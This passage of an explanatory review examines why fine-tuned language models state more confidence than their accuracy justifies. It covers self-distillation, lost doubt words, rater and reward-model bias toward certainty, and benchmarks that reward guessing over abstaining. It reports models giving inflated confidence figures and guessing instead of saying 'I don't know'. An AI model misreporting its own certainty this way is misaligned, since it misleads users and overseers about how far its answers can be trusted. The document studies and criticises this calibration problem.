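The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on chemistry questions and using software tools. Both models were already fine-tuned, so "before" means before self-distillation. All figures, including the overconfidence gap in the last column, are percentages.

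| Model and task | Method | Stated confidence, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDFT | 89.7 → 97.2 | 31.0 → 49.1 | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDPO | 89.7 → 93.5 | 31.0 → 80.6 | 58.7 → 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDFT | 97.1 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 67.6 | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDPO | 97.1 → 97.3 | 64.7 → 66.2 | 32.4 → 31.1 |
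| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDFT | 83.1 → 88.2 | 33.8 → 45.2 | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDPO | 83.1 → 94.9 | 33.8 → 63.0 | 49.3 → 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDFT | 91.1 → 98.1 | 54.4 → 67.6 | 36.7 → 30.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDPO | 91.1 → 98.5 | 54.4 → 68.0 | 36.7 → 30.5 |

In all eight of the paper's comparisons, self-distillation raised accuracy more than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score also improved in every case. These results contradict the paper's claim that self-distillation "systematically *worsens*" overconfidence and widens the gap.

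A weaker claim still holds, which is that Qwen's added confidence on chemistry offset part of the improvement in calibration from its added accuracy. Qwen was already stating 90% confidence when it was right 31% of the time, so a rise in accuracy to 49% didn't justify more confidence. If its confidence had stayed at 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy after SDFT would have been 41 points instead of 48.

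High confidence can also become uninformative. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, so ties score zero. For Qwen on tools, this measure fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT because nearly every answer had the same confidence. However, it rose in six of the eight comparisons.

The evidence fits the claim better when models are tested outside the domain they trained on. When models were trained with SDFT on one of the two tasks and tested on the other, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened in all four combinations. It grew by less than a point in three of them. In the fourth, Olmo was trained on tools and tested on chemistry, and its stated confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3% while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%, which widened the gap by 8 points. Qwen's ECE on chemistry rose only from 58.7 to 59.9 points,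 although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "complete calibration collapse".

They also suggest that the same process explains the overconfidence of commercial models, since most of the twelve large models they tested stated far more confidence than their accuracy on chemistry justified. The developers haven't disclosed enough about their training for anyone to check this. Two of the twelve weren't overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 had a mean confidence of 83.8% and an accuracy of 83.8%, while GPT-5.2 had a mean confidence of 60.8% and an accuracy of 63.3%.

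### Replacing the confidence target

The first proposition implies that the right target for the student's stated confidence is its own success rate. Zhang and colleagues use this target in a method they call *calibration-aware on-policy distillation* (CaOPD). For each question, the student writes eight responses without help, and a program checks them. If five are right, the success rate is 0.625. The procedure replaces the confidence figures in the student's response and the teacher's prompt with this number, then distills as usual. The reasoning tokens come before the confidence figure, so their targets hardly change. New samples during training keep the success rate up to date as the student improves.

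| Model and task | Method | Accuracy, ordinary → CaOPD | ECE, ordinary → CaOPD | Gap, ordinary → CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDFT | 49.1 → 50.0 | 48.6 → 26.6 | +48.1 → −11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | SDPO | 80.6 → 80.3 | 15.7 → 14.1 | +12.9 → −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDFT | 67.6 → 70.6 | 32.1 → 22.8 | +32.0 → −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDPO | 66.2 → 70.9 | 29.8 → 13.3 | +31.1 → −5.7 |
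| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDFT | 45.2 → 44.8 | 42.9 → 17.6 | +43.0 → +8.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | SDPO | 63.0 → 64.0 | 28.6 → 24.1 | +31.9 → +22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDFT | 67.6 → 72.1 | 30.4 → 17.7 | +30.5 → +17.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDPO | 68.0 → 67.6 | 31.4 → 18.0 | +30.5 → +11.0 |

With CaOPD, accuracy fell in three of the eight results, by at most 0.4 points, and rose in the other five. ECE improved in every case, and right answers more often got higher confidence than wrong ones. Since each pair of runs differed in the confidence target, the trial is good evidence that the ordinary target had been keeping stated confidence high. It doesn't show whether the high confidence came from the teacher's knowledge or from the "1.0" in its prompt, because CaOPD overwrites that number as well.

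The small average gaps make the results look better than they are. Qwen's gap on tools after SDFT with CaOPD was −0.7 points, but its ECE was 22.8, so large errors in both directions were cancelling out. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right about 58% of the time after CaOPD but stated about 30% confidence. It was underconfident by almost 30 points, although Zhang and colleagues call this a faithful reflection of its limits.

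The training also transferred unevenly. After CaOPD on tools, Qwen's confidence on chemistry dropped to 33.4%, while its accuracy was 44.3%. After CaOPD on chemistry, it still stated 95.4% confidence on tools, where its accuracy was 64.7%. The second result suggests that the model partly learned how confident to be on chemistry questions, although Zhang and colleagues say it learns a general skill of judging its own uncertainty.

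SDPO already samples several responses per question, so CaOPD adds only the checking. With SDFT, it needs eight extra responses per question. With only one to four, the model stayed overconfident, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to targets that are too coarse. For tasks without an automatic check, they tried replacing the success rate with the share of the student's answers that agree with the teacher's. This worked nearly as well, giving an ECE of 27.1 points for Qwen on chemistry and 24.0 on tools.

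### Lost expressions of doubt

A student can copy certainty in its reasoning as well as in the percentage it states at the end. Models trained to reason at length often write "wait", "maybe" or "hmm". In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared in the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, to 100 mathematics problems, varying how much help the prompt contained. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

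| Help in the prompt | Score | Average length in tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Doubt words became rarer even relative to the length of the response. When the prompt contained the solution without its reasoning, the score more than doubled, but few doubt words disappeared. The large drop came only when the prompt contained a compact response or a full chain of reasoning that the model could follow.

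To test whether the loss of doubt does any harm, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on 800 correct responses written without help and on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the model scored 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on those written with the solution in view. On MATH500, a larger and easier set, the corresponding scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%. The responses written with the solution in view were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of missing doubt from that of missing reasoning.

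A companion paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), addressed part of this problem. The group gave each model no solutions and told it to reason without expressing uncertainty or doubt, then used SFT to train it on 800 of its own correct responses.

| Model | AIME24 problems solved out of 30, before → after | Score, before → after |
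|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 → 13 | 80.0% → 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 → 9 | 50.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 → 3 | 16.7% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 → 1 | 16.7% → 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 → 2 | 13.3% → 6.7% |

Robert and Qader warn that scores on this benchmark can vary by 15 points between random seeds, so the small drops are weak evidence by themselves. The 32B model's 37-point drop is much larger than that variation.

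The same loss occurs in on-policy self-distillation. Kim and colleagues trained the 7B reasoning model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised its AIME24 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions lowered it by about 40% of its original value. Updating the teacher to follow the student made the loss larger. They interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. They also ran GRPO while penalizing the ten doubt words, even in correct responses. The responses became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is the best evidence that the missing words themselves matter, since no teacher or solution was involved.

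Self-distillation may have raised accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiments because the tasks were narrow. Their chemistry questions come from a collection that Kim and colleagues also examined, which contains only six main types of problem. A model that has practised all six can answer without stopping to reconsider. When Kim and colleagues limited the mathematics training to 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter, but the trained models did worse on new competition problems than before training. The narrowing gap between confidence and accuracy in the eight comparisons may therefore also depend on narrow tasks. Where accuracy falls, any rise in confidence widens the gap, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask for confidence figures, so their results don't show how large it became.

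Doubt words are also a poor guide to whether a model is wrong. In the companion paper, an automated judge examined cases where reasoning models had questioned a step without any visible error, and found that the reasoning had gone wrong in only about a quarter of them. Doubt words still helped when Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts by two base models and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", after which about 15% of the attempts recovered. A student that stops using these words has fewer chances to catch its mistakes, and its accuracy can fall while its answers sound more certain.

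### Confidence inherited from the label

If students copy certainty, a cautious teacher should make them more cautious. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) proves a version of this for its own distillation loss: as the student approaches the teacher, its entropy approaches the teacher's, so a student that starts with lower entropy must become less certain. The paper describes such a student as overconfident, but this means only that it is more certain than the teacher, which may itself be badly calibrated. In experiments on mathematics, *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that including the tokens on which the student is already confident gave higher accuracy and lower ECE than the standard method. It also reports that a teacher's corrections can lower excessive confidence. Whether a teacher's calibration carries over to students that act as agents is largely untested, according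 to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

The most direct test varied only the source of the confidence figure. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer trivia questions 20 times each, giving its reasoning and a confidence each time. They then set the confidence figure from one of four sources and trained the base version of the model on 10,000 of the resulting responses. One source was a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the chance of a right answer from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes just before answering. The others were the model's measured success rate on the question, the agreement among its sampled answers, and the confidence it had originally stated.

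| Source of the confidence label | ECE on TriviaQA | Average ECE on three other trivia sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.8 | 54.2 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 15.9 | 52.2 |
| Measured success rate | 9.3 | 22.7 |
| Sampling agreement | 6.3 | 23.6 |
| Probe | 2.4 | 11.3 |

All four students had about the same accuracy. The student taught from the model's own figures remained nearly as overconfident as the original. The probe-taught student's training put extra weight on the confidence tokens, which this student's did not, but removing that weight raised the probe-taught student's average ECE on the other sets by only 1.6 points.

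Each student also reproduced the errors in its training labels. Xi and colleagues examined the quarter of answers where the original model's stated confidence exceeded the probe's estimate by the most. On those answers, the student taught from the probe stayed within 16 points of the probe on average, while the student taught from stated confidence was 59 points away. Sampling agreement was far below the probe's estimate on 13.4% of the questions, where it understated accuracy by 38 points because the model was often right without repeating the same answer. The student taught from sampling agreement was too cautious on those questions. The failed run in which Cacioli trained a model almost entirely on "95%" fits the same pattern.

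These results are relevant to CaOPD, which uses the measured success rate as the label. In the trivia experiments, that label reduced miscalibration much less than the probe did. On MMLU it worsened calibration, raising ECE from the original model's 8.5 points to 10.9, while the probe lowered it to 2.3. Yet the success rate was the more accurate label, with a typical error of 0.066 on the MMLU training questions, compared with 0.255 for the probe.

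Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn the probe's estimates more easily because they come from the model's own hidden state. Success rates also reflect differences between questions that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the student can only memorise those. To test this, they trained one student on labels that kept the probe's ranking of the responses but used the numerical values of the success rates. Its ECE averaged 14.5 points on the other trivia sets, compared with 23.3 for a student trained on the success rates' ranking with the probe's values. Most of the probe's advantage therefore came from its ranking. CaOPD might suffer less from the problem, since it measures the student's own success rate and keeps updating it, whereas Xi and colleagues measured success rates only once, using the original model.

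A student taught from the probe's estimates also learns the probe's errors. On some MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. The probe gave these answers an average 67% chance of being correct, and the student was no better at identifying them as wrong.

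## The view that raters, reward models and tests favour certainty

Most preference data lack the confidence labels that Xi and colleagues used, but people's tastes could still raise a model's confidence. If raters mark down answers that express doubt, a reward model trained on their choices will give such answers lower scores, and preference tuning will make them rarer. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" may have the same effect. This account deals directly with what a model writes, which was hard to explain through reward optimisation. Researchers have examined each step of the account, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

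### Raters and doubt

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers marked the texts for errors and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

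| Tone | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers checked 300 texts under five kinds of instruction, so each of their error rates is based on about 60 texts, and they knew what they were looking for. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for these limitations to explain.

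Other crowdworkers scored the same texts for overall quality. The cautious texts got the lowest scores, and across all texts quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. That correlation is hard to interpret, because the study measured assertiveness by asking how "assertive and persuasive" a text was, and a good product description is supposed to persuade. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores is penalised less for answering wrongly than for declining to answer.

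Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same tendency in four preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. They expected raters to favour expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", but these appeared slightly less often in the chosen texts (2.72%) than in the rejected ones (2.95%). Expressions of doubt were also less common in the chosen texts (4.47%) than in the rejected ones (5.02%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favour of certainty.

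Their own figures make the contrast less sharp. Expressions of certainty and of doubt both lowered a text's chance of being chosen by about 9% compared with plain text. The two differed only when compared directly, with doubtful texts losing to certain ones by 8%. The data also don't show that raters disliked the doubt itself. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer exam questions and express their confidence, 53% of the answers worded with certainty were right, against 32% of those worded with doubt. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore also have favoured the certain answers.

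A preference for text without words of certainty or doubt may be enough to make models sound certain, though. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings like "I'm certain it's", so removing "I think" makes an answer sound about as sure as adding "I'm certain". They relied on doubtful openings about 10% of the time.

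People also act on doubt, sometimes unwisely. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 chooses and places one. In four versions of the experiment, participants couldn't see which piece the model had placed and had to judge from its message whether to accept the move. 36% of the moves were right. The last column is calculated from that figure.

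| Message from the model | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | All moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 65% |
| Description, plus hedges placed using the true answer | 73.7% | 36.4% | 50% |
| Description, plus hedges placed using the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54% |

Well-placed hedges helped people reject wrong moves without making them much less likely to accept right ones. The model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to where the hedges should go. Of the 42 hedges it produced, 13 were on right moves, and people accepted only 49% of those moves, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge.

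Poelitz and colleagues measured acceptance, and a rater comparing two answers might judge differently. But if a developer used acceptance as the reward, the original messages would score best, above even messages with perfectly placed hedges, although the originals gave people no way to tell right moves from wrong ones.

People can learn to use an assistant's expressions of doubt if they find out which answers were right. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an assistant worded all its right answers with certainty and all its wrong ones with doubt, and participants saw the outcome of each round. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the certain answers and almost none of the doubtful ones. Someone who rates a text once and never finds out whether it was true can't learn this way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that annotators often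 have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. Confident wording could be such a cue, though they didn't test this.

### What reward models do with confidence

The evidence about reward models is stronger. Zhou and colleagues took the reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on the four datasets, and used it to score answers to questions about capital cities, with the answers worded in 30 ways. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers worded with certainty 0.82 and answers worded with doubt −1.86.

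The reward model favours plain answers over doubtful ones, as the raters did, but by a much larger margin. Developers usually train a reward model so that a difference of d between two scores predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(d), where σ is the logistic function. The scores of the plain and doubtful answers differ by 5.89, which corresponds to a probability of 99.7%. In the datasets, raters preferred plain text to doubtful text by only about 9%. Short answers about capitals are unlike most of the texts in those datasets, so the reward model may be extrapolating badly.

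Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to confidence stated as a number rather than in words. They used RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. The number was a random whole number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. In the cleanest comparison, two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, and the reward models consistently gave the higher score to the copy with the higher number. They did this for the worse answer of each pair as well as for the better one, where it is reasonable. When the better answer had the low number and the worse answer had the high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher far more often than they had without any numbers.

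Every reward model that Leng and colleagues tested had this bias, in varying degrees. It was weaker when they left out the instruction that asked for a confidence score and explained the scale. The models were all available by 2024, so the results don't show whether current reward models have the same bias.

The source of the bias is unclear. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally don't include requests for a confidence score or answers that give one. Raters therefore can't have directly taught these reward models that a 9 is better than a 2. The models must have generalised from something else, perhaps from how raters treat doubtful wording or from ordinary text, where high ratings tend to go with good things. If the source is ordinary text, the bias would exist even if raters had no preference for certainty.

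### From the scores to the model's answers

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty shows how such scores would change a model's wording. With β at 1, a difference of 5.89 multiplies the odds of a plain answer over a doubtful one by e^5.89, or about 360. A model that at first split its answers evenly between the two would then express doubt in about 0.3% of them. "I'm certain" would also become less common, since those answers score 3.21 below plain ones. But if a prompt requires some expression of confidence, the scores should favour certainty over doubt.

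Zhou and colleagues found that in 2023, nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families expressed any degree of confidence in only 5% of their answers when the prompt contained only the question. When prompts also asked for an explanation, an expression of confidence or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Three of the nine models, including the smallest Llama 2 model, didn't favour certainty.

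The best clue to when stated confidence rises comes from three related versions of GPT-3. Only the version trained with human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt; the base and supervised fine-tuned versions did the reverse. These were released models that may have differed in other ways. Hosking and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind. At a given level of quality, raters found Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models had different base versions and data.

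Leng and colleagues compared the numerical confidence that two models stated before and after preference tuning, one with PPO and the other with DPO. On all six benchmarks, the original models used a fairly wide range of scores, while the tuned models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. The researchers then ran PPO themselves, which let them vary one thing at a time. In the ordinary PPO run, no prompts asked for confidence. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for it, so the reward model scored the number along with the answer. Two further runs corrected the reward in ways described below.

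The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, in percentage points, for Llama-3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, which the model could rarely solve that way, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The averages are calculated from the six results.

| Benchmark | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Corrected reward model (PPO-M) | Corrected calculation (PPO-C) |
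|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| *Average ECE* | 42.6 | 41.1 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 33.4 |
| *Average AUROC* | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

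Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but here expected calibration error (ECE) fell on four of the six benchmarks. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose or fell by at most 1.7 points.

ECE depends on both confidence and accuracy, and PPO improved accuracy on most of these benchmarks. Mean stated confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. For Llama, the sum was between 87% and 99% before PPO, and ordinary PPO raised it slightly on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. When the training prompts included requests for confidence, the sum was at least 98.8% on every benchmark. On GSM8K and object counting, the sum was exactly 100% and the AUROC was exactly 0.5, as they would be if the model rated every answer 10 out of 10.

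So the reward model's bias has a large effect when the reward model scores a stated number, and little effect otherwise. Its contribution to the rise in stated confidence in released models depends on how often their training prompts asked for confidence, which developers seldom disclose.

The results for DPO were similar. In a released version of Llama-3-8B, ECE was lower after DPO than before on four of the six benchmarks, but accuracy plus ECE rose on all six, by 0.8 to 4.8 points. Stated confidence probably rose, but accuracy rose more on most benchmarks.

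### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They took pairs of clearly good and clearly bad answers and made two versions of each answer, one with a random high confidence number and one with a random low one. They then trained the model to score the good answer higher when its confidence number was high, and the bad answer higher when its number was low. The method needs only the existing preferences, not information about which answers are factually correct.

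The PPO-M run and the run with confidence requests used the same prompts and starting model, and differed only in the reward model. ECE was lower with PPO-M on all six benchmarks for both Llama and Mistral. This is the best evidence in the chain that a reward model's bias can cause overconfidence in the model it trains.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence number s (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), has the reward model score the bare answer, and compares this score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward is

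$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

with w set to 2. An answer that scores one point above average earns an extra 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. High confidence now pays off only on better answers.

PPO-C lowered Llama's average ECE the most, but its reward formula can't train a model to state intermediate confidence, such as 70%. The reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so it is highest at 100% when the expected score is above average and at 0% when the expected score is below average. It is therefore not a proper scoring rule. The score also comes from a reward model, which can rate an incorrect answer above average.

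Neither correction made Llama's confidence much more informative. Its average AUROC stayed close to its level before PPO, so ECE improved mostly because the model stated lower confidence in general. On TruthfulQA, the confidence score it gave most often fell from 10 after ordinary PPO to 9 after PPO-M. On GSM8K, the model trained with PPO-C was right 10% of the time, and its ECE implies that it still stated about 90% confidence. Using both corrections together worked worse than using either alone on every benchmark.

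PPO-M and PPO-C had little effect on general quality. On MT-Bench, which scores answers in conversation out of 10, Llama got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. Larger values of w in PPO-C improved calibration but lowered this score slightly.

An extension to DPO that adds the same comparisons between high and low confidence numbers to the loss did better. Starting from a version of Mistral-7B already trained with DPO, it lowered average ECE from 39.5 points to 26.4 and raised average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. More than half of the improvement in ECE didn't depend on the confidence numbers, since ordinary DPO on the same additional answers lowered ECE to 32.5. But ordinary DPO didn't improve AUROC, so the model seems to have learned something from the numbers about which answers to trust.

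### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination on how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

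A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, an answer with probability p of being right is worth

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so "I don't know", which scores zero, is the better reply. For a penalty of c points, the two replies have equal expected scores when the chance of being right is c/(1+c), which is 75% when c is three.

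Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold, t, first and stating it in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t, and it would lose t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty would be one point for a threshold of 50% and nine for 90%. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the threshold is unstated, it is unclear how cautious the examiner wants the model to be, and no single model will do best for every penalty.

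The grading method can change which model ranks higher, as two models trained by Gekhman and colleagues show. The model trained with "I don't know" labels got about 36% of all questions right and declined 41%, while the model trained without them got 43% right. Ordinary grading counts only correct answers, so it ranks the second model higher. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, and assuming that the second model answered everything, the first scores about +14 per 100 questions and the second about −14.

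In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score conversations from 1 to 10, but its rubric could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They argue that even a good separate test of hallucination will have little effect while all the others reward guessing.

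The argument about incentives is sound, but a benchmark changes a model's parameters only when developers act on the results, either by keeping the training recipes that score well or by training on similar questions. Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under two grading schemes to measure how strong the effect is. In RLVR the reward follows this grading, so the incentive against abstaining applies directly to training.

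As with RLVR, this kind of grading gives a model a reason to answer but no reason to state high confidence. The argument also doesn't explain the paper's best-known example, GPT-4's loss of calibration during reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's charts show the probabilities of the letters A to D on questions where abstaining wasn't an option.

### Confidence that rises without raters

Answer probability also rises in training that uses neither raters nor reward models, so they can't be necessary for the rise. Examples are Huang, Lu and colleagues' multilingual SFT and Jin and colleagues' GRPO runs on mathematics problems.

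Raters' taste for certainty could plausibly explain confident wording after SFT too, because the example answers often come from models that have already been through preference tuning, or from people who were asked to write well. A student model that is trained on few hedges will write few. But this taste doesn't explain why a model would put more probability on one answer. "I think it's Canberra" and "It's Canberra" name the same city. If a reward model scores the second higher, training moves probability from the first to the second, and the odds of Canberra against Sydney stay the same. Something else has to concentrate probability on one city, and optimising for any reward can do that, even when no one prefers certainty.

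The timing also suggests two causes. In the GPT-3 family, expressions of certainty outnumbered expressions of doubt only after training with human feedback. In the Tülu 3 recipe, the number of wrong answers given with near-certain probability had already quadrupled after SFT, before any preference tuning. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody measured both wording and probability in the same model.

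The rise in stated percentages is the hardest to attribute to a cause. They rose in all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons of self-distillation, which used no raters or reward model at that stage. But both models had already been fine-tuned and stated at least 83% confidence on average. Earlier preference tuning could have produced the tendency to state high numbers, and self-distillation could have only strengthened it. However, Leng and colleagues' Llama model already stated high confidence after supervised fine-tuning alone, before PPO.

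## The view that tuned models keep their uncertainty but misreport it

A tuned model that writes "95%" may still have a better estimate internally. On this view, fine-tuning preserves the information that separates the model's reliable answers from its unreliable ones, and the error arises when the model converts this information into a number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, and Cacioli both call this a "readout failure". If they are right, developers only need to connect the stated number to a signal that already exists, rather than teach the model when it is likely to be wrong.

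### Early evidence from temperature and prompting

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model that had been tuned on human preferences with reinforcement learning. Its answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were much too extreme, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely repaired the calibration. For a question with two options, this lowers a probability of 95% to 76% and one of 99% to 86%. Dividing by the same number for every question adds no information about any particular one, so the repair could work only if tuning had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence while preserving which answers were less certain.

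Later models were harder to correct, and temperature scaling removed only about half of the error in those that Xiao and colleagues tested. It also doesn't change a stated percentage if the program always picks the most likely token, because that token is the same at every temperature.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence in their answers as percentages. These were usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). The models evidently had some information about their accuracy that their answer probabilities no longer reflected.

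This result doesn't hold for every model. In Proskurina and colleagues' nine tests of smaller tuned models, stated confidence had a higher ECE than answer probability in eight and tied with it in the ninth. But Xi and colleagues got the same result as Tian and colleagues with Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers. On TriviaQA, its stated confidence had an ECE of 17.8 points, compared with 25.1 for its answer probability. Such a model's written reasoning has usually arrived at an answer before the model gives it, which pushes the answer's probability towards 100%.

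### Reading accuracy from the hidden state

More recent work looks for the signal inside the model. The usual tool is the probe, which Xi and colleagues also used to teach students to state better confidence. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Xi and colleagues chose the probe's weights w and constant b to predict which of Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions were right. They then tested the probe on 1,000 new questions from each of four sets.

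| Question set | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 17.8 | 1.5 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 52.9 | 1.4 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 43.6 | 7.8 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 66.1 | 7.5 |

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the model's stated confidence was not adjusted using such data. Xi and colleagues also gave stated confidence this advantage, by using the marked TriviaQA answers to replace each stated figure with the model's actual accuracy when it stated that figure. On TriviaQA, the corrected figures had an ECE of 1.3 points, as good as the probe's. On the other three sets, their ECE averaged 27.4 points, compared with about 6 for the probe. The hidden state therefore seems to contain information about accuracy that is missing from the stated number and applies to new kinds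 of questions.

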